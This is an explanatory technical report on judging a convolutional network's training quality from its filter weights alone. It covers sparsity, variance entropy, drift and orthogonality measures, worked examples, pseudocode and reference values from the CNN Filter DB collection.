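# Judging how well a convolutional network was trained from its filter weights alone

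## Convolution filters and the question put to their weights

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns from examples, most often to recognise what an image contains. Most of what it learns is stored in its filters, which are small square grids of numbers called weights. A downloaded trained network includes these weights in a file, and a weight-only check tests the network using this file, without running any images through it. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) proposed such a check in *CNN Filter DB*, calling it "data-agnostic", to find layers that training had left in a poor state. How far to trust these checks depends on what filters do and how training shapes them.

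### From one filter to a layer

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network applies a 3×3 filter by laying it over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplying each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adding up the nine products.

| Image patch | Filter | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 9 |
| 2, 3, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 9 |
| 1, 2, 8 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 8 |

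The products sum to 21, a strong response to a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. The mirror image of this patch gives −21. On a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the response is 0.

The filter then moves along by one pixel and the calculation repeats. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the number of positions along each axis as (i − k) + 1 for an image i pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide. A 3×3 filter therefore has 30 × 30 positions on a 32×32 image, and adding a one-pixel border of zeros around the image keeps the output at 32×32. The grid of responses is an output channel. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the efficiency of this design to the fact that each output depends only on a local patch and the same weights are used at every position. The filter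 needs nine weights, whereas linking every pixel of a 32×32 image separately to every point of a 32×32 output would take 1,048,576.

A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and layers further in often have hundreds. For each output channel, the layer has a separate filter for every input channel and adds their responses together position by position. The stack of filters for one output channel is called a filterbank. A layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 128 filterbanks of 64 filters each, for a total of 8,192 filters and 73,728 weights. Papers on pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller) often use "filter" for the whole stack, and in that sense the same layer has only 128 filters.

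After the sum, most networks apply an activation function. The most common, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the 21 above would stay 21 and the −21 would become 0. Stacked convolution layers without such a step between them would amount to a single linear operation, no matter how many there were.

Filters come in other sizes, but 3×3 became the preferred one largely because of *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which improved markedly on earlier designs with networks of 16 to 19 weight layers and very small filters. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains that stacked small filters can replace a large one with fewer parameters. Two 3×3 filters in succession cover a 5×5 region with 18 weights, compared with 25 for a single filter,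 and three cover a 7×7 region with 27 weights instead of 49.

### What training does to the weights

Before training, software fills the filters with small random numbers, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Kaiming He and colleagues, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), observed that networks with more than eight convolution layers had difficulty learning when the initial weights had a fixed standard deviation such as 0.01, so they set the spread according to the size of the layer. Kumar (2017), in *On weight initialization in deep neural networks*, gives their rule as a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of inputs to each unit. In the layer with 64 input channels, N is 64 × 9 = 576, so the weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Each initial weight is unrelated to its neighbours in the grid, and filters that still look this way after training are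 a reason to suspect that the network was poorly trained.

Training runs labelled images through the network in small batches. A loss function condenses the errors on a batch into one number, L, and calculus gives the gradient: how fast L would rise if each weight w rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the learning rate. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a full training run usually takes many.

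Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, so each training step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction. The gradient offsets this shrinkage in filters that help with the task, but filters that contribute nothing shrink toward zero. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight that receives no gradient from the task by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps less than 1% of it remains. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that a regularizing effect like this causes the many near-zero filters (filters with all nine weights close to zero) in their oversized networks.

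Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), steadies training by standardising each channel. It subtracts the channel's average over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. With it, they matched the best classifier they knew of on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, in 7% of the training steps.

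Doubling every weight in a filterbank doubles the responses, along with their average and standard deviation, so the normalization cancels the change. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, list this among the changes to the weights that don't affect a network's behaviour. Another is reordering a layer's output channels, provided the next layer's filters follow the same order. The raw size of a weight therefore means little unless it is compared with others in its layer, and a measure that depended on channel order could give different ratings to two networks that behave identically.

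A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to reach its accuracy on a task. Gavrikov and Keuper deliberately produced such networks by training several standard designs at different depths on simple image sets such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. The smallest versions were already almost perfectly accurate and the larger ones were only marginally better, so Gavrikov and Keuper counted the larger ones as overparameterized. Whether a network is overparameterized depends on the task, so the same network might be a sensible size for harder images.

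At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the images that raise the loss as much as possible without being large enough to mislead a person. The network then updates its weights on the changed images. This is meant to improve adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. Networks trained in the ordinary way have very little adversarial robustness, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

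### Principal components and singular values

The nine weights of a 3×3 filter can serve as coordinates, so each filter is a point in nine-dimensional space, and the 8,192 filters of the example layer form a cloud. Principal component analysis describes the cloud's shape by finding the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until it has nine. Each direction is a 3×3 pattern called a principal component. Adding the nine patterns in the right proportions to the layer's average filter rebuilds any filter in the layer.

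The singular values measure how far the cloud extends along each component. A standard matrix routine, the singular value decomposition, computes them from a table with one filter per row and nine columns, after each column's average has been subtracted. The square of one singular value, divided by the sum of all nine squares, is the share of the total variation that lies along that component.

If every filter were a scaled copy of the edge filter above, all the points would lie on one line and the first component would account for 100% of the variation. If all the weights were independent random numbers, the cloud would be roughly a ball and each component would account for about 11%. Variance entropy, one of the main measures in a weight-only check, combines the nine shares into a single number that shows where a set of filters falls between these two extremes.

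Researchers still treat filters as points in this way. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) uses these points to track how a network's filters become organised during training. It first centres each filter and scales it to unit length, which removes differences in strength and leaves only shape. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) used singular values differently, applying them to a layer's whole weight matrices in hundreds of public models.

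### Three verdicts, and the reasons for seeking them without data

The first possible verdict is that a network is undertrained, because training stopped too early or ran short of data. The sign of this is a layer of random-looking filters. The second is that the network is larger than its task needs, which near-zero filters and filters of nearly the same shape would suggest. The third is that the network is not robust to adversarial changes. Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among ImageNet classifiers, the robust models had more varied filters than the ordinary ones and almost no near-zero filters in their deeper layers.

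The weights support some of these verdicts more directly than others. Random initialization has known statistics, so a layer can be compared with them to judge whether it is untrained. Whether a network is too large depends on its task, and whether it is robust depends on the attack, but the weight file contains neither. A verdict on size or robustness must therefore rely on patterns in other networks whose tasks are known and whose robustness has been measured. Bad layers can also have more than one cause. Gavrikov and Keuper expected too few training images or epochs to produce them, just as excess size does.

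Such indirect evidence is worth considering because the person using a network often did not build it. Martin and colleagues describe the common industrial case, in which a user receives a finished model without the training data, the test data or the details of the training, and new labelled data can be very expensive. They also note that training and test error typically do not track other properties of interest, such as robustness. Public documentation supplies little of the missing information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Training datasets were disclosed for only 14% of them.

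A user may also have images, but not from the conditions in which the network will be used. A network trained on daytime street scenes may be used at night, when its daytime accuracy is a poor guide. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates accuracy on unlabelled images from new conditions, given labelled images from the original conditions and the same classes in both. Because the method needs images from both settings, its user has much more to go on than someone with only the weights.

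In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Convolutional networks are only part of that total, which also includes language and speech models. Popularity is little help in sorting the repositories, since only 66,909 of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB had two or more likes. A program that uses only the weight files could at least pick out the obviously broken models.

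### Held-out images as the standard

The usual way to judge a classifier is to run it on labelled images left out of its training and count the correct answers. When such images are available, this test is hard to improve on, and it takes only seconds or minutes on ordinary hardware. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, a random sample of 1,000 images will usually give an estimate within two percentage points, and even 200 images will usually give one within about four.

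Testing can be practical even when there are many candidate models. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, agree that testing every public model in full is infeasible. Instead, they gave all the candidates in a family the same few questions, dropped all but 100 after the first round, and spent the rest of the budget on those that remained. With an average of 50 questions per candidate, the search typically found a model ranked around third or better. Their candidates were language models, so the figure of 50 may not apply to image classifiers, but the method should still work because a few dozen images are enough to reveal a badly broken classifier.

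In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues call accuracy on held-out data "a very strong baseline". They say they use weights alone mainly to understand training, and they consider saving the computation of a test run a minor advantage.

One of their experiments measured the gap. They fitted a predictor to the weights of very small networks, then used it to rank 216 much larger ones by test accuracy. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. Depending on the width of the networks, the weight-only ranking reached a τ of 0.28 to 0.59, while ranking the same networks by their accuracy on their own training images reached 0.64 to 0.83. Leaving ties aside, the predictor put 64% to 80% of pairs in the right order, and training accuracy 82% to 92%. The weights therefore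 carry some signal, even across architectures, but a crude measure that uses data did better at every width. The predictor's task was harder because these networks were unlike those it had learned from, but a weight-only check of a network downloaded from a stranger would face much the same difficulty. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a more recent paper on learning from network weights, warns that performance predictions can be unreliable outside the architectures and data behind them, and that using them to choose a model requires validation on the intended task.

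Held-out accuracy does not by itself reveal excess size or poor robustness, but both can be tested directly when images are available. One can attack the network and count how many answers change to test robustness, or remove part of it and measure the accuracy again to test for excess size. These tests take more work than measuring accuracy alone, and a weight-only check would save some of that work if it reliably showed which networks were worth testing. Without suitable images, the alternative to a weight-only check is to rely on the model's documentation.

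## Extracting the filters and computing the measures

A weight-only check turns each layer of the downloaded network into a table with one filter per row, then computes a few numbers from that table. Sparsity, variance entropy and orthogonality each describe a single layer, while drift compares two sets of filters. Gavrikov and Keuper's *CNN Filter DB* used sparsity, variance entropy and drift. Their *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) compared robust networks with ordinary ones, refined how these measures are computed and added orthogonality.

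### From the weight file to a table

The weights of a convolution layer form a four-dimensional array, or tensor. In the neural network library PyTorch, its size is c_out × c_in × 3 × 3, where c_out and c_in are the numbers of output and input channels. Keras, another library, puts the two grid dimensions first, so anyone reading a Keras file has to reorder the dimensions before building the table. Otherwise, each row will mix weights from different filters.

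Gavrikov and Keuper avoided such differences by converting every model to ONNX, a file format that many libraries share, but they warn that newer versions of the format may fuse separate operations. If the converter merges batch normalization into the convolution before it, it multiplies each filterbank by its own constant. This can change sparsity and variance entropy even though the network behaves as before, so comparisons are safest between files that went through the same conversion. Older PyTorch files from a stranger can also run hidden code when a program opens them. The safetensors format avoids this risk because it holds only the weights.

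The next step is to choose the layers. Gavrikov and Keuper kept only regular convolutions with 3×3 filters and left out transposed convolutions, which image generators often use to enlarge their channels. In ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, this covers 16 of the 20 convolution layers. In ResNet-50, which uses many 1×1 filters, it covers only 16 of 53.

Each 3×3 grid then becomes a row of nine numbers, read from left to right and top to bottom. Any other order would give the same results, as long as it was the same for every filter. The example layer from earlier, with 64 input and 128 output channels, gives a table X with n = 8,192 rows.

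### Near-zero filters and sparsity

Sparsity is the share of near-zero filters in a layer:

S = (number of filters with max |w| ≤ ε₀) / n

Here max |w| is the filter's largest weight, ignoring signs, and ε₀ is the near-zero threshold. In the robustness study, Gavrikov and Keuper set ε₀ to one hundredth of the largest weight in the layer. If that weight is 0.5, ε₀ is 0.005, so a filter whose largest weight is 0.004 counts as near-zero, but a filter with eight zeros and one weight of 0.006 does not. If 2,048 of the 8,192 filters fall below the threshold, S is 0.25.

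Because this threshold scales with the layer's own weights, doubling all of them leaves S unchanged, but S then depends heavily on the largest weight. In a freshly initialised layer with 64 input channels, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.06 and S is zero. A single stray weight of 10 would raise ε₀ to 0.1 and put roughly 40% of the filters below it. Checking the few largest weights in a layer helps show whether a high S can be trusted.

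Compressed files need similar care. If a file stores weights as 8-bit integers with one scale for the whole layer, neighbouring values differ by 1/127 of the largest weight, which is only slightly smaller than the threshold. Training in 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers seems harmless. Gavrikov and Keuper trained their CIFAR-10 networks both ways and found only marginal differences in filter shapes.

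### Explained variance and variance entropy

Variance entropy measures how varied the filters in a layer are. As described earlier, the calculation centres the table by subtracting the column averages, then applies the singular value decomposition, which splits it into three matrices:

X − X̄ = U Σ Vᵀ

X̄ holds the column averages, which together make up the layer's average filter. The rows of Vᵀ are the nine principal components, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ to σ₉, from largest to smallest. The explained variance ratio of component i is its share of the total variation:

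aᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₉²)

The formula for variance entropy is then

H = −(a₁ log₁₀ a₁ + a₂ log₁₀ a₂ + … + a₉ log₁₀ a₉)

A ratio of zero adds nothing to the sum. (The formula in the robustness study lacks the minus sign, but the text describes H as non-negative.)

Four filters are enough to show the arithmetic. Two are the vertical edge filter from earlier, multiplied by 3 and by −3, and the others are a horizontal edge filter and its negative.

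| Filter | Row in the table |
|---|---|
| Vertical edge × 3 | −3, 0, 3, −3, 0, 3, −3, 0, 3 |
| Vertical edge × −3 | 3, 0, −3, 3, 0, −3, 3, 0, −3 |
| Horizontal edge | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Horizontal edge × −1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1 |

Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. The vertical and horizontal patterns are at right angles, which makes them the first two principal components. The squared weights of the vertical filters add up to 108 and those of the horizontal filters to 12, so the ratios are 0.9 and 0.1. This gives H = 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14.

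H ranges from 0, when all the variation lies along one component, to log₁₀ 9 = 0.954, when it is spread evenly over nine and each ratio is 1/9. In the robustness study, Gavrikov and Keuper pooled the filters of their ordinarily trained networks and found ratios of 0.67, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which give an H of 0.52. The ratios for the robust networks began at 0.39, 0.21 and 0.14 and give an H of 0.75. These figures describe many layers pooled together, after scaling every filter to the same size, so they are not a benchmark for a single layer.

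H is only informative when a layer has many filters. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that c_in × c_out must be much larger than nine. After centring, a table with n rows has at most n − 1 singular values above zero. Two filters therefore always give an H of 0, and five can't exceed log₁₀ 4 = 0.60, however different they are. This effect fades with more filters. Sixteen random filters average about 0.8, 64 about 0.92, and 8,192 very close to 0.954. The randomness threshold, above which a layer counts as random, therefore depends on n.

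### Removing near-zero filters first

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper computed H from all the filters in a layer, but in the robustness study they removed the near-zero ones first. Removing them can change H a lot. Suppose that half of a layer's filters are zero and the other half scatter evenly, in all nine directions, around an average filter. Suppose also that the average filter is six times as long as the standard deviation of the scatter in any one direction. With the zeros included, the filters form two clumps, the line between them accounts for 70% of the variation, and H is 0.53. Without the zeros, only the even scatter is left, and H is 0.95.

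Removing near-zero filters keeps H from measuring the same defect as S. It also makes values from the two studies not strictly comparable, so a user needs to know which version a reference value comes from.

The same example shows a weakness in H. The remaining filters all resemble their average, yet H is almost at its maximum because centring has removed what they share. So although a low H is good evidence that the filters vary along only a few patterns, they may all be variations on one filter even when H is high. A user can check for this by comparing the length of the average filter with the spread around it.

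### Scaling filters to compare their shapes

Two filters can have the same shape but very different sizes. To compare shapes alone, Gavrikov and Keuper divided every filter by its largest weight, ignoring signs:

f′ = f / max |f|

A filter of all zeros stays as it is. After this step, the vertical edge filters in the table above are the same size as the horizontal ones. Both ratios become 0.5, and H rises from 0.14 to 0.30.

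Scaling is appropriate when comparing filters from different networks or depths. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the average size of filters falls with depth and varies widely between models, so drift between unscaled filters would partly reflect differences in size.

They did not scale filters when computing H for a layer. Without scaling, a filter's influence on H grows with the square of its magnitude, so weak filters, which add little to the output, also have little effect on H. Scaling would multiply the weights of a filter just above the near-zero threshold, and any noise in them, by up to a hundred relative to the strongest filter.

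This is also why near-zero filters must be removed before scaling. Otherwise a filter with weights around 0.0001, whose shape may be pure noise, would count as much as one with weights around 0.5. In the robustness study, Gavrikov and Keuper removed them to reduce their "hefty impact" on comparisons of shape.

### Drift between two sets of filters

Drift (D) measures how much two sets of filters differ in their distribution of shapes. The sets can come from two layers, two networks, or one network and a reference collection. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) introduced it with an earlier collection of 391 models.

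Both sets need the same principal components, or their numbers would refer to different patterns. The robustness study obtained these by decomposing all the scaled filters together. If one set is much larger, it will largely determine the components, so drawing equal numbers of filters from each may help.

Each filter then has nine coefficients, which give the amount of each component needed to rebuild it from the average filter. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the coefficients as the rows of U, but their formula for rebuilding a filter works only if each entry is first multiplied by its singular value. Projecting the centred filters onto the components gives the correct coefficients directly.

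For each component, a histogram shows how the coefficients of each set are distributed. It has 70 bins of equal width, from the smallest to the largest coefficient in any of the sets under comparison. If P(x) and Q(x) are the fractions of the two sets that fall in bin x, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all the bins. It is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they separate, but swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Adding both directions makes it symmetric:

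KL_sym(P‖Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

D is the sum of these divergences over the nine components, each multiplied by its explained variance ratio:

D = a₁ KL_sym(P₁‖Q₁) + … + a₉ KL_sym(P₉‖Q₉)

Suppose there are two bins, and on the first component one set splits evenly between them while the other splits 90% to 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, or 0.88 in total. If the sets match on every other component and the first has a ratio of 0.9, D is 0.79. If the mismatch were instead on a component with a ratio of 0.1, D would be 0.09. The weighting stops patterns that hardly occur in the filters from dominating the comparison.

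A value of D is comparable with a published one only if both use the same logarithm base. Gavrikov and Keuper specify base 10 for H but give no base for the logarithm in D. Natural logarithms are usual for this divergence and give values 2.3 times as large as base 10 does.

Empty bins cause more trouble, because the formula would divide by zero. Gavrikov and Keuper raise any fraction below a minimum, ε, to that minimum, but their formula doesn't specify its value. If a bin holds 10% of one set and none of the other, it adds about 1.2 to the divergence when ε is one in a million and about 2.5 when ε is one in a trillion. The range of the histograms also affects the divergence. One extreme coefficient widens all 70 bins, which leaves most of the filters in a few of them, and adding a third network to a comparison can change the range and so the drift between the other two.

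Small sets of filters also drift apart by chance. Two random samples of 8,192 filters from the same distribution would typically have a D of about 0.02, because the filters fall into the 70 bins slightly differently in each sample. For two samples of a million filters, D would be close to 0.0001. Drift between small layers is therefore hard to interpret unless one also measures the drift between random halves of a single layer.

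### Orthogonality between filterbanks

Orthogonality measures how little the filterbanks of a layer overlap. Two filterbanks that point in the same direction produce output channels that differ only in scale, so one of them is redundant. In the robustness study, Gavrikov and Keuper add that orthogonal weights help gradients pass through the network during training.

The calculation needs a differently shaped table, with one filterbank per row. The example layer has 128 rows of 64 × 9 = 576 weights. Dividing each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) gives a table B of unit-length rows. Multiplying B by its own transpose then gives the cosine between every pair of filterbanks: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The score is

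orthogonality = 1 − ‖B Bᵀ − I‖₁ / (c_out × (c_out − 1))

Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each filterbank's comparison with itself. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of all remaining entries. Some software libraries use the same notation for the largest column sum, which would give a wrong result here.

For two filterbanks with a cosine of 0.6, the matrix has two off-diagonal entries of 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, which divided by 2 × 1 gives 0.6, so the orthogonality is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A cosine of −0.6 would give the same score, because reversing the sign of a filterbank doesn't change how redundant it is under this measure.

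Gavrikov and Keuper compare filterbanks rather than individual filters to limit the computation. The example layer has 8,128 pairs of filterbanks but more than 33 million pairs of filters. Another reason to compare filterbanks is that the layer's 8,192 individual filters would have to overlap heavily however good the training was, because at most nine directions in nine-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another.

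The score is an average over all pairs, so a few exact duplicates can go unnoticed. One duplicated pair in a layer of 128 filterbanks lowers it by only about 0.0001. The score also depends on the length of the filterbanks. Random filterbanks of 576 weights score about 0.97, while random ones of 27 weights, the length in a first layer that reads three colour channels, score about 0.85. A high score alone is therefore not a sign of good training, and comparisons make most sense between layers of the same size.

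### Depthwise, 1×1 and larger filters

The formulas need some changes for other kinds of convolution layer. The table below gives the number of filters and the range of H for layers with 64 input and 64 output channels.

| Layer type | Filters | Weights per filter | Maximum H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular 3×3 | 4,096 | 9 | 0.954 |
| Depthwise 3×3 | 64 | 9 | 0.954 |
| Regular 1×1 | 4,096 | 1 | 0 |
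| Regular 5×5 | 4,096 | 25 | 1.398 |
| Regular 7×7 | 4,096 | 49 | 1.690 |

In a depthwise layer, each filter is applied to a single input channel, and the results are not summed across channels. H is less reliable with only 64 filters. The denominator of S must be the actual number of filters, because using c_in × c_out would give 4,096 and make S 64 times too small. Orthogonality is misleading here because two filters with identical weights are applied to different channels and can both be useful.

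A 1×1 filter is a single weight and has no shape, so H is always zero and drift can only reflect a difference in sign. Sparsity still works as the share of near-zero weights, and orthogonality still works because a filterbank of 64 such weights has a direction.

Larger filters raise the maximum of H. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of weights per filter scales it from 0 to 1 for every filter size, but a layer with larger filters also needs far more of them than a 3×3 layer would. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 192 filters of 49 weights each, which is rather few. The sparsity criterion is also stricter for this layer, because all 49 weights in a filter must be below the threshold. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded the first layers of ImageNet models from their robustness study because those layers use larger filters.

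### Pseudocode and the published implementation

The pseudocode below gives the whole procedure for one layer. Here k is the number of input channels per filterbank, which is c_in in a regular layer and 1 in a depthwise layer.

```
measure_layer(W):                       # W has size c_out × k × 3 × 3
    F = reshape W to (c_out·k) × 9      # one filter per row
    e = largest |weight| in F / 100
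    Z = rows of F with every |weight| ≤ e
    S = number of rows in Z / (c_out·k)

    X = F without the rows in Z
    X = X − column averages of X
    s = singular values of X
    a = s² / sum(s²)
    H = −sum(a · log10(a))              # skip zeros in a

    B = reshape W to c_out × (k·9)      # one filterbank per row
    B = each row of B / its length      # drop all-zero rows first
    m = number of rows in B
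    G = B · transpose(B) − identity
    orthogonality = 1 − sum(|G|) / (m·(m − 1))

drift(F1, F2):                          # near-zero filters already removed
    scale each filter by its largest |weight|
    X = F1 stacked on F2
    c = column averages of X
    U, s, Vt = SVD(X − c)
    a = s² / sum(s²)
    C1 = (F1 − c) · transpose(Vt)
    C2 = (F2 − c) · transpose(Vt)
    D = 0
    for i = 1 to 9:
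        r = smallest to largest value in column i of C1 and C2
        P, Q = 70-bin histograms of column i over r, as fractions
        raise every value in P and Q to at least eps
        D = D + a[i] · sum((P − Q) · ln(P / Q))
    return D
```

The last line of the loop computes both directions of the divergence at once. The robustness study does not cover filterbanks that are entirely zero, so dropping them to avoid dividing by zero is this report's own choice.

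Gavrikov and Keuper provide their notebooks for the robustness study in a public repository, *cvpr22w_robustnessthroughthelens*. They last updated it within months of creating it in 2022, and it depends on versions of numerical libraries from that period, so it may not run on a current system without changes. The filters are available as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), a 16.1 GB download.

A ready-made package is easier to use. PyPI's *torchconvquality*, which Gavrikov released for PyTorch models, computes sparsity and variance entropy for every 3×3 layer with a single command. It uses the same near-zero threshold of 1% by default and offers H both with and without near-zero filters, but its list of measures doesn't include orthogonality or drift. The documentation on PyPI also gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which are useful for checking one's own code. Three of the 16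 layers are enough to show the range:

| Layer | Filters | Near-zero filters | S | Variance entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1.0.conv1 | 4,096 | 513 | 0.1252 | 0.8244 |
| layer2.0.conv1 | 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 0.9162 |
| layer4.1.conv2 | 262,144 | 471 | 0.0018 | 0.2193 |

The entropy column may be on a different scale from the formula above. According to the documentation, a value over 1 indicates random filters, but the formula can't give more than 0.954. Measuring a large, freshly initialised layer with the package would show which scale it uses. A result near 0.954 would mean the package uses the plain formula, and a result near or above 1 would mean its values need converting before comparison with those in the two studies.

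## Setting reference values from large collections of trained filters

A variance entropy of 0.5 is ordinary in the last layers of a network but low in the first ones. Establishing this requires measurements from many trained networks. For 3×3 filters, the main published source is the collection that Gavrikov and Keuper released with *CNN Filter DB*. The paper gives typical values of H and S and shows how much filters differ between networks. It doesn't give a threshold beyond which a layer is bad, so a user still has to choose suitable networks for comparison.

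### What the collection contains

Gavrikov and Keuper gathered 647 models and extracted 1,464,797,156 filters from 21,436 layers. The models cover 11 tasks, such as classification, object detection, image generation and segmentation (giving every pixel a label). The models were trained on 71 datasets, which Gavrikov and Keuper sorted by hand into 16 image categories, including natural scenes, medical scans, handwriting and astronomy. More than half of the models, 355, are ImageNet classifiers. When Gavrikov and Keuper introduced drift, their collection had 391 models, 13,015 layers and 524,563,289 filters.

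The full file, about 100 GB, holds the original weights, along with each layer's depth and its model's architecture, task and training data. A user can therefore select part of the collection and calculate separate reference values for it. This is often necessary because the published averages cover the whole collection, including adversarially trained models and networks deliberately made too large for their simple image sets. The supplement to *CNN Filter DB* lists 89 of these oversized networks, about 14% of all the models in the collection.

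### Typical variance entropy and sparsity

| Statistic | Value in CNN Filter DB |
|---|---|
| Mean H over all layers | 0.69 |
| Mean H from the first layers to the last | 0.75 falling to 0.5 |
| Mean S over all layers | 0.12 |
| Mean S at different depths | 0.099 to 0.14 |
| Layers with S below 0.01 | 56.5% |
| Layers with S above 0.5 | 9.9% |

Depth is relative to the model, so the last tenth is two layers in a 20-layer network and ten in a 100-layer network. Average sparsity was highest in the last fifth of the layers, although the most extreme outliers were in the first tenth.

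The mean is a poor guide to the sparsity of a typical layer. More than half of the layers have almost no near-zero filters, while the 9.9% with S above 0.5 account for at least two-fifths of the overall mean. A layer with the mean S of 0.12 therefore has a larger share of near-zero filters than most layers in the collection.

A sound network can differ from these averages. The ResNet-18 in the previous section is a standard, widely used ImageNet classifier, yet its layer1.0.conv1 has an S of 0.1252, and its layer4.1.conv2 has an H of 0.2193, far below the average for deep layers even if the package's scale differs slightly. An unusual value in one layer is a reason to look at comparable networks, since many ResNet-18s may well have the same low value in the same layer.

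The published H values include near-zero filters, so a user who removes these filters before computing H needs new reference values. Gavrikov and Keuper also do not state the near-zero threshold behind their sparsity figures, and it may differ from the 1% threshold in their robustness study. Recomputing H and sparsity from the stored weights solves both problems.

### Four shapes of filter distribution

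Two layers can have the same H even though their filters are distributed very differently. A scatter plot shows the difference. Each axis represents one principal component, and each dot represents a filter, positioned by its coefficients for those two components. Gavrikov and Keuper scaled the filters before plotting them, then sorted the plots into four types.

| Type | Appearance | What it suggests | Example |
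|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | One smooth cloud, densest in the middle | Varied filters, or filters that training barely changed | Depth-estimation models |
| Spikes | Small, dense hotspots | Many filters with nearly the same shape | Medical CT models |
| Symbols | Several clumps, or an irregular or off-centre figure | Little variety of shape or many near-zero filters | A very large EfficientNet classifier |
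| Point | Almost all dots at the centre | A large share of near-zero filters | Oversized networks for handwritten digits |

We would expect a well-trained network to produce a sun, but random initial weights also produce a smooth cloud. The plot therefore can't distinguish a good layer from an untrained one, so H is needed to tell them apart. Symbols don't prove that a network is poor either. The EfficientNet in the table shows them even though it was trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, before its final training on ImageNet.

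The plot is no substitute for S, because scaling enlarges even very weak filters to full size, so a layer can have many near-zero filters without showing a point. No numerical rule separates the four types, and two people could reasonably disagree about whether a plot shows spikes or symbols. The earlier study had only three types, without the point.

### How much drift retraining produces

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if training starts from different random numbers. The value of D between two such networks is a useful baseline, because a value no larger than this is no evidence of a difference in training.

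Gavrikov and Keuper measured the effect of the random seed by training small networks on CIFAR-10 several times and changing only the seed. Their ten copies of ResNet-9 reached validation accuracies between 94.57% and 94.86%, and D stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, D stayed below 0.026, a limit about 50 times as high. They suspect that the skip connections in ResNets, which add a layer's input to its output, smooth the loss surface, whereas with other designs training can end at more different solutions.

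The small number of filters may be a simpler explanation. This version of MobileNetV2 has only 7,232 filters of size 3×3, nearly all of them depthwise. Two random samples of 8,192 filters from one distribution typically have a D of about 0.02 (see the previous section), so chance alone could produce most of the MobileNetV2 figure. A baseline from one architecture is therefore unsafe to use for another with far fewer filters.

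Both baselines also leave out ordinary differences in training, such as changes in learning rate, number of epochs or weight decay. Two well-trained ResNets from different developers could easily drift further apart than two trained with the same script. The ResNet-9 figure is therefore best treated as the minimum drift to expect, and finding the normal range requires measuring drift between independently trained networks.

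### Drift between families, tasks, image categories and depths

Across all pairs of models in the collection, the average drift was 0.90 on the first principal component, 0.78 on the sixth, 0.69 on the third and 0.58 on the second. All four values are more than a thousand times the ResNet-9 baseline. Architecture seems to matter most, since Gavrikov and Keuper found more drift between individual architectures in the earlier collection than in any other grouping. Drift was much smaller within a family. ResNet classifiers drifted very little from one another, except for models with many near-zero filters.

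Classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation gave similar filters. Segmentation and detection models typically contain a classification network, so much of the comparison is between classifiers, which weakens this evidence. The main exception was the GAN discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, whose filters looked close to random. In the 391-model study, Gavrikov and Keuper reported higher drift between tasks even for related architectures and the same data, though one of the outliers, super-resolution, was represented by a single model. After the collection grew to 647 models, they concluded that drift was mostly independent of the task.

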